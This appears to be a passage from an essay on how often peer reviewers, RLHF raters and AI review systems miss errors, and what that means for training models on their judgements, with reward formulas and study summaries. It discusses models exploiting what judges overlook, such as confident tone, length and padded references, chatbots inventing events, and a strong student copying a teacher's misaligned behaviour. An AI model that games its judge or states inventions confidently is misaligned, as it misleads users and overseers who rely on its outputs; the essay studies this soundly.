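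A company can also measure how often a rater agrees with colleagues on the same items. This finds people who click at random, but it may count against someone who knows more than the others. In the example of the two medicine doses, the minority who picked the right dose would have low agreement scores. A rater who fears losing work has a reason to guess what the others will choose.

Companies can easily drop raters. Casilli's *New Report by AFP* reproduces an account of almost 250 people losing their jobs at GlobalLogic in September 2025, after several had complained about pay discrepancies. Outlook Business describes allegations that GlobalLogic had been replacing experienced raters with cheaper ones. Katya's first project stopped two days after she joined, and a supervisor cancelled it a few days later. Frequent turnover probably reduces skill somewhat, because raters leave before they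 have learned a project's typical errors, whereas a journal reviewer may spend decades reading work in the same field.

### Reviewers and raters who use language models

Silverchair's 2026 survey found that 53% of reviewers use AI for review tasks, mostly without guidance from the publisher. NISO's *New Report Highlights Growth in Use of AI by Peer Reviewers* (2026) summarises a separate survey of about 1,600 researchers by the publisher Frontiers, in which over half had used AI in reviewing. The share was 77% in China and 31% in North America. "Use" can mean anything from correcting grammar to writing the report.

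Manusights (2026), a company blog, reports that an analysis classed 21% of reviews at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, as fully AI-generated. This is not a reliable estimate for journals, because software that detects AI-written text makes mistakes and machine-learning researchers may rely on AI tools more than other scientists do.

Some raters also use AI to do their work, though no one seems to have measured how often this happens in current preference work. Mint quotes a Mercor spokeswoman who said the company's time-tracking software is partly meant to stop contractors using AI to critique AI, and that the company has caught some doing so. The best-known estimate is from 2023, when Veselovsky and colleagues concluded that 33% to 46% of the crowd workers they hired to summarise medical abstracts had used a language model. Copying a summary from a chatbot saves more effort than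 copying a preference, so the share among preference raters could well be lower.

AI help might improve the work of reviewers and raters, since EduPanel caught a mistake that all 12 experts had accepted. But it can also make them miss the same things. If three reviewers paste the manuscript into the same model and send back its report, the editor in effect gets one review instead of three. If raters do the same, random error becomes systematic error, and the developer pays human wages for judgements that an AI grader would have supplied far more cheaply.

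### Would more time or money raise detection?

The payment trials can't show whether payment changes the error-detection rate, because the researchers didn't plant any errors. Cotton and colleagues found no difference in review quality, but editors scored only 62% of the reports, and they judged how good each report was rather than how many errors it missed. At *Biology Open*, editors rated each review on a three-level scale. In an open review of the pilot, readers, one of whom works for the BMJ, pointed out that the editors apparently knew which reviews the journal had paid for. Gorelick argues that the journal kept its rigour, citing an acceptance rate that stayed at 33% to 35% for three years, but a journal can keep publishing about a third of its submissions while its reviewers miss more errors.

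The evidence on time is also thin. In an observational study of BMJ reviewers, Black and colleagues (1998) found that spending longer on a review was associated with better quality up to about three hours, but not beyond. This may be because conscientious reviewers spend longer. In the BMJ's training trial, reviewers improved after a course without reporting that they spent more time. Aczel and colleagues' 2025 overview of peer review cites an analysis of randomised trials in which measures aimed at reviewers improved quality only a little. Another review of 22 trials found that adding a statistical reviewer improved manuscripts the most. That suggests who reviews a paper matters more than how long they spend on it, or at least that extra hours won't help someone who doesn't know what to look for.

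Money should probably matter more for raters than for reviewers, because it can change who does the work. Journals already get experts to review for free, and a $250 payment mostly makes them more likely to finish. A developer that raises its rate from $20 an hour to $200 can hire a doctor instead of a generalist, and the doctor will probably catch more medical errors. That gain would come from expertise, so it gives no reason to expect the same generalist to do better on double the pay.

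Reviewers have more time, usually work near their own field and can turn down a paper they don't feel able to judge. Raters have a narrower question to answer, better pay if they are specialists, and regular tests against known answers. Using the 25% to 33% from the journal experiments as an estimate for raters assumes that these advantages roughly cancel out, which nobody has measured. The journal figure is probably too high for a generalist with 15 minutes to check an answer full of citations, and it may well be too low for a specialist who spends three hours on one problem.

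An experiment on reviewers would not need to be large. Suppose a researcher planted nine major errors in a paper and wanted to know whether doubling reviewers' time, or paying them $250, raises the detection rate from 30% to 40%, an increase of 0.9 errors. Reviewers in the BMJ trial differed from each other with a standard deviation of 1.9 errors. By standard sample-size formulas, about 70 reviewers in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference, far fewer than the BMJ recruited. Two more groups of the same size could review a clean version, to measure false alarms. A labelling company could run the experiment more cheaply because it already has check items with known answers. It would only have to give half its raters twice as long for a few weeks and compare the scores.

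## Which errors each kind of judge misses

Extra time and pay help judges find only the errors they can recognise. The journal experiments tested reviewers on errors that researchers had chosen and planted. Authors also make honest mistakes that nobody has listed in advance, and AI systems make mistakes that a person rarely would.

### Commission, omission and context

An error of commission is a mistaken statement on the page. *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) describes a robotics paper whose text gives 500 steps for an optimisation, while a table gives 1,000. Anyone who compares the two can see that one is wrong. Other errors of commission are harder to notice. Another paper gave the size of a public dataset as 30 million pairs when it holds about 0.3 million, and a reader had to know the dataset to see the mistake.

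An error of omission leaves out something the text should include. For example, a report of a drug trial may omit whether the staff enrolling patients could see which treatment the next patient would get. If they could, they might have steered sicker patients into one group. No sentence in the report is wrong, so reviewers will notice the gap only if they already know what a trial report should contain.

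An error of context is a statement that might be fine elsewhere but doesn't fit the situation. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) asked Le Chat, Mistral's chatbot, to plan a trip to Japan for someone who wanted to see the cherry blossom but could travel only in mid-May. It suggested three cherry blossom festivals held at other times of year, and mentioned only at the end that the trees have usually finished flowering by mid-May. A judge has to compare the answer with the request to find this problem, because checking that each festival exists would not reveal it. The study's evaluators rarely reported errors of this kind.

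The major errors in the BMJ's training trial were mostly weak methods, misreported data and unjustified conclusions, while omissions appeared mainly among the five minor errors. The trial's detection rates of about 30% therefore mostly reflect how often reviewers catch errors that they can point to on the page.

### Honest errors in published papers

Omissions seem to be harder to catch. *Impact of peer review on reports of randomised trials* (Hopewell, Collins and colleagues, 2014) compared the first and last drafts of 93 trial reports against CONSORT, a standard checklist of what a trial report should include. The reports came from a group of medical journals that publish every draft along with the reviewers' comments. The table shows how many reports lacked each of four checklist items. Its first column adds the gaps that the authors filled during review to those that remained.

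| Item | Missing at submission | Added during review | Still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the random order was produced | 46 | 11 | 35 |
| How staff were kept from foreseeing assignments | 59 | 9 | 50 |
| Whether the study was blinded | 57 | 11 | 46 |
| How the sample size was calculated | 41 | 9 | 32 |

Authors filled 40 of these 203 gaps, or about 20%. The manuscripts had a median of two reviewers. If two reviewers each had an independent 30% chance of noticing any given gap, together they would notice about half of the gaps.

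The 20% is not a detection rate, though, because editors or authors may have spotted some of the gaps, and authors occasionally ignored a reviewer who had spotted one. The sample excludes manuscripts that the journals rejected, perhaps because of such gaps. A trial can also be sound even if its report leaves out a detail.

Reviewers could have found most of these gaps quickly, since Hopewell and colleagues needed only 15 to 20 minutes to check a report against the list. A review by Cochrane, an organisation that summarises medical research, concludes that emails reminding reviewers to check the items probably have little or no effect on how complete the published reports are. But *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* reports that junior researchers trained to use an online checklist tool spotted inadequate reporting more accurately than the journals'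 usual process. A tool with a question about each item probably works better than a reminder because the judge no longer has to think of what might be missing.

Reviewers sometimes made papers worse. In 15 of the 93 reports, authors added subgroup or similar analyses that a reviewer had asked for, without saying the analyses were unplanned. If researchers test a useless treatment in ten separate subgroups at the usual 5% threshold, they have a 40% chance of at least one "significant" result. Three authors overstated their conclusions after a reviewer's comment, and two added a new outcome to the trial. Hopewell and colleagues list 24 harmful changes and 99 that improved the reporting. Planted-error experiments don't measure this harm, because they count only what reviewers find. A rater can do similar damage by preferring an answer for a feature that makes it worse.

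Bianchi and colleagues looked for errors of commission that had survived review. They built a checker from GPT-5, an OpenAI model, and ran it on 2,500 papers from two leading AI conferences, NeurIPS and ICLR, and the journal TMLR. It searched only for mistakes with a clear right answer, such as wrong formulas and miscalculated tables, and flagged an average of 4.66 per paper. The researchers checked 316 of these flags by hand and confirmed 263 (83%). They also planted 90 mistakes in copies of their own papers, and the checker found 60% of them. If both rates held for every paper, the average paper would contain about 6.5 real mistakes. This estimate is rough because the researchers checked flags only in papers where the checker had reported at least one potentially serious mistake.

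Most of the mistakes were minor, but the researchers judged 86 of the 263 serious enough to affect a paper's results or mislead a reader. In one paper, a single misuse of probability theory invalidated three of the four main theoretical results. These counts don't give the reviewers' detection rate, because nobody knows how many mistakes the reviewers had already caught. The counts do show that mathematical errors, which made up 54% of those flagged, often get past authors and reviewers who have the formula in front of them.

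The checker flagged a correct definition in one paper as an error, apparently because the paper used the letter Z for a quantity that most papers call something else. An AI grader that expects the usual notation may penalise sound but unusual work.

### What misleads people judging AI text

The way an answer is written can mislead raters. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested this in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, using models that are now obsolete. One group of crowdworkers rated the quality of answers from 1 to 5, and another marked specific errors. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality score most, while factual errors lowered it much less.

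The researchers then gave the models hidden instructions to write either authoritatively or cautiously. They carefully marked 300 of the examples themselves and compared their marks with the crowdworkers'. The crowdworkers missed more factual errors when the answer sounded confident. The crowdworkers also reported more factual errors in the cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer in the cautious ones.

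Quality scores correlated with how assertive an answer seemed (0.68) and how complex its language was (0.53). These correlations don't prove that tone raised the scores, because good answers may sound more assertive. The researchers found fewer factual errors in the more complex answers, so complex language was a reasonable cue in this experiment.

Crowdworkers' general impression of an answer also affected how they judged its details. Hosking and colleagues sometimes paired an answer with a question it was not written for. Crowdworkers rightly called the answer irrelevant, but they also rated it less factual, although its facts had not changed.

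In 2025, Oliveira and colleagues found similar habits among people rating newer chatbots. Three academic researchers rated answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Le Chat over three rounds without knowing which chatbot wrote each one. They tended to give higher marks to longer answers and to answers with more references, whether or not the references were relevant. Gemini's answer to a question about bus passengers' rights was 1,551 words long and Le Chat's was 386, but Gemini's was not correspondingly better.

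In the last round, some questions were about things that don't exist. Gemini described the outcomes of an AI and democracy summit in Brussels that never took place, and cited credible sources on related subjects. When asked about changes in a fictitious UNESCO charter, it correctly said that the charter didn't exist but listed changes anyway, and none of the three evaluators reported the problem. The study had only three evaluators and 23 questions, too few to estimate how often people miss such errors. But these evaluators knew the purpose of the study, so ordinary raters may well do no better.

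Judging an answer by its length, tone and references is reasonable when the writer is a person. Someone who writes 1,500 orderly words about passengers' rights and cites a dozen sources has usually read something about the subject, and someone who is guessing tends to write less. A language model can write a long answer almost as easily as a short one, and can describe an invented summit as smoothly as a real one. These features are therefore weaker evidence that a model's answer is right, and training on raters' choices may strengthen them.

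### When AI agents write the papers

Experience with people can mislead experts in another way, because AI systems combine strengths and weaknesses that rarely go together in a researcher. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central research questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when the data a model receives no longer resemble its training data. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, and had six days and $3,000 of model use for each question. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as conference reviewers would.

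The agents did the engineering with almost no help. They ran hundreds of experiments, fixed faulty computing equipment and supplied code to reproduce every result. The original authors still rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They objected mainly to the agents' judgement about what to test. Both agents relied on small datasets that were hand-picked or artificial, and one concluded from a few failed attempts that no method of the kind requested could work.

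Human researchers who can run that many experiments cleanly have usually also learned how to choose a fair test. A reviewer who took the first skill as a sign of the second would have been wrong about both of these papers. It is less clear that an ordinary reviewer would have accepted them, and nobody sent them to one to find out. Both papers exceeded the conference's page limit, and their writing was dense and hard to follow, unlike the fluent prose that misled the evaluators in the chatbot study.

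There were also only two papers. The graders knew that an AI had written them, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. A repeat of one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models.

Other AI systems also reviewed the agents' work and found many of the problems the authors found, including the hand-picked data. But they listed the worst problems alongside many small ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of starting again, so a judge can detect a flaw without recognising how much it matters. The agents' own system never recommended acceptance in its reviews, but both papers were bad, so this doesn't show whether it would have recognised a good one.

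### Whether judges miss the same errors

Adding judges reduces random misses but not shared ones, and both can produce the same average detection rate. If judges work independently and each has a 30% chance of finding any given error, three judges would all miss an error 34% of the time, and at least one of ten would almost always find it. If they instead find half of the errors 60% of the time and never find the other half, the average is still 30%, but three judges would all miss an error 53% of the time, and even a hundred would miss half of the errors.

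Researchers can tell the difference by counting how often two judges miss the same error. If judges are equally skilled and work independently, then

$$P(\text{both miss}) = (1-\bar d)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(d)$$

where $\bar d$ is the average detection rate and Var(*d*) is the variance in detection rates from one error to another. In the first case both judges miss 49% of errors, and in the second 58%. The excess over $(1-\bar d)^2$ measures how far the misses are systematic.

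Good evidence shows that reviewers' verdicts contain random error. Kirgis and colleagues describe two experiments, in 2014 and 2021, in which NeurIPS had separate committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions to accept or reject, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had been repeated. But these experiments compared verdicts, and committees that disagreed about a paper may still have missed the same mistake in it.

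Evidence of shared misses is mostly anecdotal. *(Errors in statistical tests)^3* (Phillips, MacLehose and Kaufman, 2008) describes a 2004 paper that criticised statistical errors in the journal *Nature*. The 2004 paper tested whether the last digits of published p-values were evenly spread, but used the wrong kind of distribution. Its reviewers missed the mistake, which a critic corrected two years later. The reviewers, the critic, and Phillips and colleagues all failed to question the assumption that the digits would be evenly spread if nobody had made an error. Another statistician pointed out that this assumption was false.

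In *Assessment of Errors in Peer Reviews Published With Articles in The BMJ*, Arthur reports a similar pattern for 12 articles from July 2021. Arthur scored the review of each article from 1 to 5. The median was 4.5 for handling errors in the study itself but only 2 for questioning the field's underlying beliefs, such as whether a diagnostic category makes sense. This is weak evidence because one person designed the scale and gave all the scores, but the pattern is plausible because reviewers from one field have usually learned the same assumptions. Instructions can also lead reviewers to miss the same errors. NeurIPS tells its reviewers to examine a paper's core arguments but doesn't expect them to verify every line, so all of them may skip the same proof.

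Raters make both individual and shared errors. In the chatbot study, three evaluators judged how relevant one answer about a train journey was, and gave it the lowest, the middle and the highest score. A majority vote would help with disagreement like that, but not with the fictitious charter, which all three let pass. A vote probably wouldn't remove the effect of a confident tone either. Hosking and colleagues generally collected about four judgements per answer and used the most common one, and the crowdworkers still missed factual errors that the researchers found.

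Studies in which people mark errors or classify texts also suggest a good deal of random error. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), three people coded the same texts, and AI models agreed better with the majority than with the individual coders on average, as one would expect if voting removed some individual slips. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), two groups marked errors in the same AI-written summaries, and their marks only partly overlapped. Some of that mismatch may come from false alarms. In *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025), researchers checked 108 error marks made by crowdworkers who had passed a qualification test and judged only 45% of the marks correct.

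AI graders share more of their errors. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. Using a different type of grader may not help much. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models and specialised decision models agreed with each other more than with the human labels, and the language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model. Some of these may be cases where the human raters disagreed, so the labels are not a perfect standard.

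A person and an AI grader may complement each other better than two AI graders do. In the span-annotation study, the AI models' correct error marks overlapped with people's marks by 24% when the error type had to match, and by 51% when only the marked text had to match. People apparently did not mark a good part of what the models correctly found.

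## How training can learn from judges who miss most errors

Training draws on thousands of judgements, and it works as long as sound work scores higher than flawed work on average. Editors, by contrast, need the right verdict on each manuscript, so a detection rate that would worry them may be good enough for training.

Suppose half of a journal's submissions contain a serious flaw, and a reviewer notices it 29% of the time, the average rate for the first paper in the BMJ's training trial (2.58 of nine major errors). That trial didn't measure false alarms, so this example uses the 10% rate of the experts who checked EduPanel. Of the submissions this reviewer passes, 56% are sound, compared with 50% of all submissions, so the editor learns very little from a pass. If the same reviewer judged 1,000 sound answers and 1,000 flawed ones, they would fault about 100 of the sound answers and 290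 of the flawed ones, a difference too large to be due to chance. By standard sample-size formulas, about 65 answers of each kind would usually be enough to detect it.

### What a pass and a fail are worth

Whether a model learns from this difference depends on the rewards. Suppose the model gains *g* when an answer passes and loses *c* when it fails. A flawed answer may also look better than a sound one, as when a summary of a drug trial exaggerates the benefit, so let a flaw that the judge misses add *b* to the reward.

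A sound answer passes with probability 1 − *f*, so on average it earns

$$R_{\text{sound}} = (1-f)\,g - f\,c$$

A flawed answer passes with probability 1 − *d*, and on average it earns

$$R_{\text{flawed}} = (1-d)(g+b) - d\,c$$

Subtracting the second expression from the first and collecting the terms in *g* and *c* gives

$$R_{\text{sound}} - R_{\text{flawed}} = (d-f)(g+c) - (1-d)\,b$$

Sound work therefore earns more than flawed work when

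$$(d-f)(g+c) > (1-d)\,b$$

With *d* = 0.29, *f* = 0.10 and *g* = *c* = 1, the left side is 0.38 and the right side is 0.71*b*, so the condition holds when *b* is below about 0.54. A judge who misses 71% of flaws can therefore still steer a model towards sound work if a missed flaw adds less than about half the value of a pass.

Developers can also increase the penalty for failure. The economist Gary Becker similarly argued in 1968 that rational offenders weigh the punishment by the chance of getting caught, so a government can deter crime with fewer convictions if it imposes heavier fines. If *c* rises from 1 to 5 in the example, sound work has the higher expected reward as long as *b* is below about 1.6.

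But a heavier penalty also falls on sound work that the judge faults by mistake. With a false-alarm rate of 10%, a sound answer earns nothing on average once *c* reaches 9. If the model can earn zero by avoiding a question, any heavier penalty will teach it to avoid questions. Even at *c* = 9, sound work earns more than flawed work only while *b* is below about 2.7. A judge's false alarms therefore limit how far penalties can make up for missed flaws.

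If *d* is below *f*, the judge faults sound work more often than flawed work. The left side of the condition is then negative, and raising the penalty makes it more negative, so no penalty helps.

The calculation compares two answers that the model is equally likely to give. On a hard question, the model may almost never give a sound answer, and reinforcement learning then has few to reward, however good the judge is.

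### Learning from wrong labels

Raters in RLHF usually compare answers instead of passing or failing them, but the difference between *d* and *f* matters there too. Suppose a rater sees one sound and one flawed answer and prefers whichever they can't fault. If they fault both or neither, they toss a coin. Then

$$P(\text{prefers sound}) = d(1-f) + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[df + (1-d)(1-f)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{d-f}{2}$$

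With the same two rates, the rater prefers the sound answer 59.5% of the time, so about 40% of the labels are wrong. The majority of 101 such labels would still favour the sound answer about 97% of the time. A reward model can get a similar benefit by pooling labels from different prompts, if it can detect what the sound answers have in common.

Training can then amplify a weak preference. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 59.5% preference corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.385. If the drift penalty τ is 0.1, the best policy multiplies the odds of giving the sound answer rather than the flawed one by *e*<sup>3.85</sup>, or about 47.

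In this example, raters fault both answers or neither in about 67% of comparisons. Real raters don't break these ties at random, and may well choose the answer that looks better. If they choose the flawed answer in more than about 64% of ties, the labels favour it overall, and training amplifies that preference just as strongly.

Machine-learning researchers study this problem as learning from noisy labels. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a correction for direct preference optimization. If raters flip a share ε of the labels at random, the corrected loss is

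$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{robust}} = \frac{(1-\epsilon)\,\mathcal{L}(y_w,y_l) - \epsilon\,\mathcal{L}(y_l,y_w)}{1-2\epsilon}$$

where *y<sub>w</sub>* is the answer the rater chose and *y<sub>l</sub>* the one they rejected. The second term subtracts the average contribution of the flipped labels. At ε = 0.5 the denominator is zero, because the labels contain no information. In the coin-tossing example 1 − 2ε is 0.19, exactly *d* − *f*, so this is the same limit that the reward condition reaches when *d* equals *f*.

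According to the guide, real noise rates mostly lie between 5% and 20%. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates a rate of 39% for HH-RLHF, a public collection of human preferences from Anthropic. It also argues that the noise varies with the pair of answers being compared, so the usual corrections, which assume a uniform rate, don't fit. Even when the average rate is tolerable, most raters can choose wrongly on some questions, as with the two medicine doses, and training then favors the wrong answers.

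Experiments with random errors are fairly encouraging. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), reward models trained on the original labels scored an average of 0.843 on RewardBench, which tests whether they prefer the better of two answers. Replacing half of the labels with random ones lowered the score to 0.757, though fewer than half were actually wrong because some random labels are right by chance. With entirely random labels, the score was 0.532, about what guessing would achieve.

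Reinforcement learning with automatic tests gives less consistent results. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced some correct answers in the key with the wrong answer the model gave most often. With up to 30% of the key wrong, models performed nearly as well as with the original key in most of the seven combinations of model and subject. Qwen models tolerated up to 70% on mathematics and science, but other combinations got worse at 50%. Llama models learned the wrong answers almost as fast as the right ones, apparently by memorising them.

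*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found measurably worse results when 20% to 30% of labels were wrong, and found no error rate low enough to be harmless. At 50% wrong labels, several algorithms designed to cope with noise still did 3.1% to 7.3% worse than ordinary training on clean data. The two papers' results may conflict less than this suggests, since a score can be close to the clean result and still measurably below it.

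In both papers, however, the errors were scattered across individual problems. A model could memorise a wrong answer to one problem but could not learn a general habit from it. Raters who trust a confident tone reward the same habit on every prompt, so these experiments tested the easier case.

### Pooling judges

At a detection rate of 0.29, at least one of three independent judges catches an error 64% of the time, but at least one also faults a sound answer 27% of the time. Despite these false alarms, the extra judges help sound work considerably. With *g* = *c* = 1, it earns more than flawed work on average as long as *b* is below about 2.1, up from 0.54 with one judge.

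This works only if a single objection counts as a fail. If two of the three judges must object, the detection rate drops to 20%, and sound work wins only while *b* is below about 0.44, a lower limit than with one judge. Majority voting works poorly for flaws that most judges miss. But it reduces false alarms to about 3% here, so a developer who uses very heavy penalties might still prefer it.

For errors that every judge misses, extra judges add only false alarms.

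AI review systems, which read a paper and list its problems, provide the best recent test of pooling. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, caught 71, and the worst, a commercial tool called Reviewer3, caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93. Running the same model three times caught no additional errors, so the gain came from using different systems.

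All seven errors that every system missed were omissions. In one paper, for example, Litvak had deleted the statement that the researchers reported all their measures and exclusions. If the eleven systems in his ranking had missed errors independently, at their individual rates, all eleven would have missed only about one error in 6,500. Some of them were the same model with different settings, so their misses were unlikely to be fully independent, but seven shared misses in 100 errors is still a lot.

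The eleven systems made 3,641 comments on the ten papers, about 360 per paper. Many were presumably duplicates. Litvak didn't measure false positives, so nobody knows how many of the comments were wrong.

Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, planted errors in papers from eight fields, including econometrics and genomics. Their best configuration, also built on GPT-5.5, caught 71.6% of them, and pooling six models raised this to 83.3%. The best system in an earlier benchmark, *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025), located 39.1% of its 713 errors within ten guesses. Different errors and scoring may explain some of the gap between the two benchmarks, and better models probably explain some too.

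Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether the systems could tell good papers from bad ones. They paired strong and weak conference papers, classified by citations, acceptance decisions and reviewers' scores, and checked whether a system made more comments on the weak one. The best system did so 83% of the time, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a small model working from a single prompt, did so 80% of the time. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had caught only 31.0% of the planted errors in the other test, which is about the detection rate of human reviewers, yet the number of comments it made was a fairly good signal of a paper's overall quality.

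This result warrants caution. The papers came from 2021 and 2022, so the models may have seen them, or discussions of them, in training. Nguyen and colleagues also compared papers at opposite ends of the quality range. The 80% is the best result among the models they tried with a single prompt.

A judge that misses most errors can also give scores that say almost nothing about quality. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, tested two older open-weight models on submissions to ICLR 2026. The models caught 12.1% of 145 planted errors, and 22.2% when the prompt included an instruction to check numbers and figures against each other. When they read only the text, their average scores were 7.0 to 7.2 for every group of papers, including the groups that human reviewers had scored at 3.4 and 6.8. Training on those scores would barely teach a model to distinguish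 good work from bad, however many papers were scored.

In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 15 astrophysics and 15 machine-learning papers, then ran AI reviewers on both the altered papers and clean copies. Skepthical, their own system, which looks up cited papers and runs calculations, caught 70.6% of the errors in the astrophysics papers. GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions did best on the machine-learning papers, catching 81.1%.

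| Papers in the test | Best single system | Evidence on false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 10 in psychology | 71% | none |
| Eight fields, econometrics to genomics | 71.6% | complaints from users |
| 15 in astrophysics | 70.6% | 2.8% of its flags clearly false |
| 15 in machine learning | 81.1% | 13.0% of its flags clearly false |
| 55 in machine learning, older models | 25% | none |

The false-positive rates in the table are the share of a system's flags that were wrong, not *f*. Skepthical raised 106 flags on the 15 unaltered astrophysics papers, about seven per paper, and a panel of AI judges considered only about three of them clearly false. If a single flag meant a fail, most of the unaltered papers would probably have failed, often for real but minor problems. Training on such a system would need a score that depends on how serious each flaw is.

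The systems in this audit often caught different errors. Zubeldia and colleagues measured the overlap as a correlation, where zero means two systems agree no more often than their detection rates would predict. Most pairs scored between 0.2 and 0.54, but Skepthical and Claude Code, an Anthropic coding agent, scored only about 0.04 on citation and numerical errors. Skepthical always retrieved the cited papers, while Claude Code often wrote short programs to check the numbers. Pooling probably works best when judges check in different ways, which may be why it helped more here than the evidence that models share mistakes would suggest.

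### Helping a judge notice more

In 2024, OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a critic model based on GPT-4, to point out problems in code written by ChatGPT (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). Contractors inserted subtle bugs into the code, and other contractors reviewed it. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each example, but CriticGPT caught substantially more of the bugs. McAleese and colleagues thought this was mainly because people wrote shorter reviews, and secondarily because they had gaps in their knowledge of particular libraries.

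They also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a rater had called flawless. When it reported a problem, contractors rechecked the answer with the critique, and in 24% of cases they agreed that the problem seriously lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second rater gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of the "flawless" answers. The comparison somewhat favors the critic, because the 24% covers only answers in which it reported a problem.

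CriticGPT also invented more problems than people did. Contractors who worked with it wrote more thorough critiques than contractors alone and made fewer false claims than CriticGPT alone. McAleese and colleagues didn't know which balance between missed bugs and false claims would lead to the best policy, and comparing several would have required a separate training run for each.

The reward condition gives a rough answer. If an aid raises the detection rate by Δ*d* and the false-alarm rate by Δ*f*, the advantage of sound work changes by

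$$\Delta d\,(g+c+b) - \Delta f\,(g+c)$$

The aid therefore helps as long as false alarms rise by less than 1 + *b*/(*g* + *c*) times the rise in detection. With *g* = *c* = 1 and *b* = 0.5, an aid that raises detection by ten percentage points helps if it raises false alarms by less than 12.5 points.

McAleese and colleagues assumed, without testing, that catching more bugs would produce a better policy. They warned that critics might introduce new consistent biases into the labels. The formula doesn't capture such biases because it treats *d* as the same for every flaw.

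Nguyen and colleagues put a newer review system online and collected feedback on 1,360 reviews. Users liked its comments 1.44 times as often as they disliked them, and most complaints were about false alarms and trivial points.

Checklists help reviewers catch omissions, which every system in Litvak's test failed to catch. *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* compared ordinary peer review with COBPeer, the online checklist tool for trial reports. The study recruited 119 junior researchers who had never reviewed a trial report, trained them online, and asked each to check one manuscript with the tool. Two experienced systematic reviewers had decided which of nine features each manuscript reported properly. Eight were CONSORT checklist items, and the ninth was whether the authors had switched the trial's main outcome.

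| | Ordinary peer review | Junior researcher with COBPeer |
|---|---|---|
| Inadequate reporting noticed (*d*) | 19.0% | 83.6% |
| Adequate reporting faulted (*f*) | 20.1% | 37.1% |
| Objections that were correct | 38% | 59% |

In ordinary review, the detection rate was 19.0% and the false-alarm rate was 20.1%. About 39% of all the features were inadequately reported, so random objections would have been right about 39% of the time, and the reviewers' objections were no more accurate than that. The difference between the two rates is small enough to be chance, but a penalty for failing this kind of review would give authors no reason to report their trials more fully. The exception was switched outcomes, where reviewers noticed only four of 36 switches but rarely objected when there was none.

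The comparison is somewhat unfair to ordinary reviewers, who had to judge the whole paper and had not been told to check these items. Some of their "false alarms" may have been reasonable requests for more detail. But manuscripts had 2.5 reviewers on average, and the study counted a problem as noticed if any of them raised it.

COBPeer raised detection by about 65 percentage points and false alarms by 17, so by the rule above it was well worth using. The benefit varied a lot between items, though. COBPeer users noticed 97% of inadequate reports of a treatment's harms, but they also faulted 92% of the adequate ones. For trial registration, they noticed 89% of inadequate reports and wrongly faulted only 5% of adequate ones. Ranking the items by detection rate alone would put harms first, even though ratings on that item barely distinguish adequate reports from inadequate ones.

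### Teachers weaker than their students

Raters may also judge answers from a model with more knowledge than they have. In 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI studied a version of this problem, called weak-to-strong generalisation, by training strong models on labels produced by weaker ones. They found that the strong models often did better than the models that had produced the labels.

This can happen because a strong model may already be able to do the task, so the labels mainly specify which task to do. The student has nothing simple to copy if a weak teacher's mistakes follow no pattern, but it can copy mistakes that do. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (2025) repeats the 2023 work's warning about copied mistakes and adds that a strong student may also pick up a teacher's misaligned behaviour.

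Later theoretical work supports this conclusion. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) analyses training the strong model briefly on the weak labels and finds that, when the labels are biased, this method doesn't converge on the right answer even with unlimited data. Mixing in other biased data doesn't generally help. The paper proposes a procedure with better theoretical properties but considers it impractical to implement.

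A developer can also use the weak teacher only for questions the strong model can't already answer. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) trains a classifier to predict which questions the strong model can answer, and uses the model's own answers for those. A classifier trained on one set of science questions worked to some degree on other subjects and harder problems. The classifier's predictions still have to be right, and a developer can check them only on questions with known answers.

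In *Critique-GRPO* (2025), an 8-billion-parameter model learned from corrections written by a weaker version of itself, and its score rose by 12.3% on average. But the critiques given to the weaker model included the correct answers, so this isn't evidence that a teacher who can't recognise the right answer would do as well. The score was also only 1.8 points higher than with an ordinary reinforcement learning method (65.55% compared with 63.75%).

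### The assumption about flaws

All of these methods need the judge's detection rate to stay roughly the same during training, so the model's flaws must not shift towards those that judges miss. Detection rates can fall a good deal when someone looks for errors that a judge will overlook. The models caught Litvak's first set of planted errors so easily that the test was useless. The best system's score fell to 71 only after he made the errors subtler, partly by deleting text.

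## What changes when outputs are optimised against the judge

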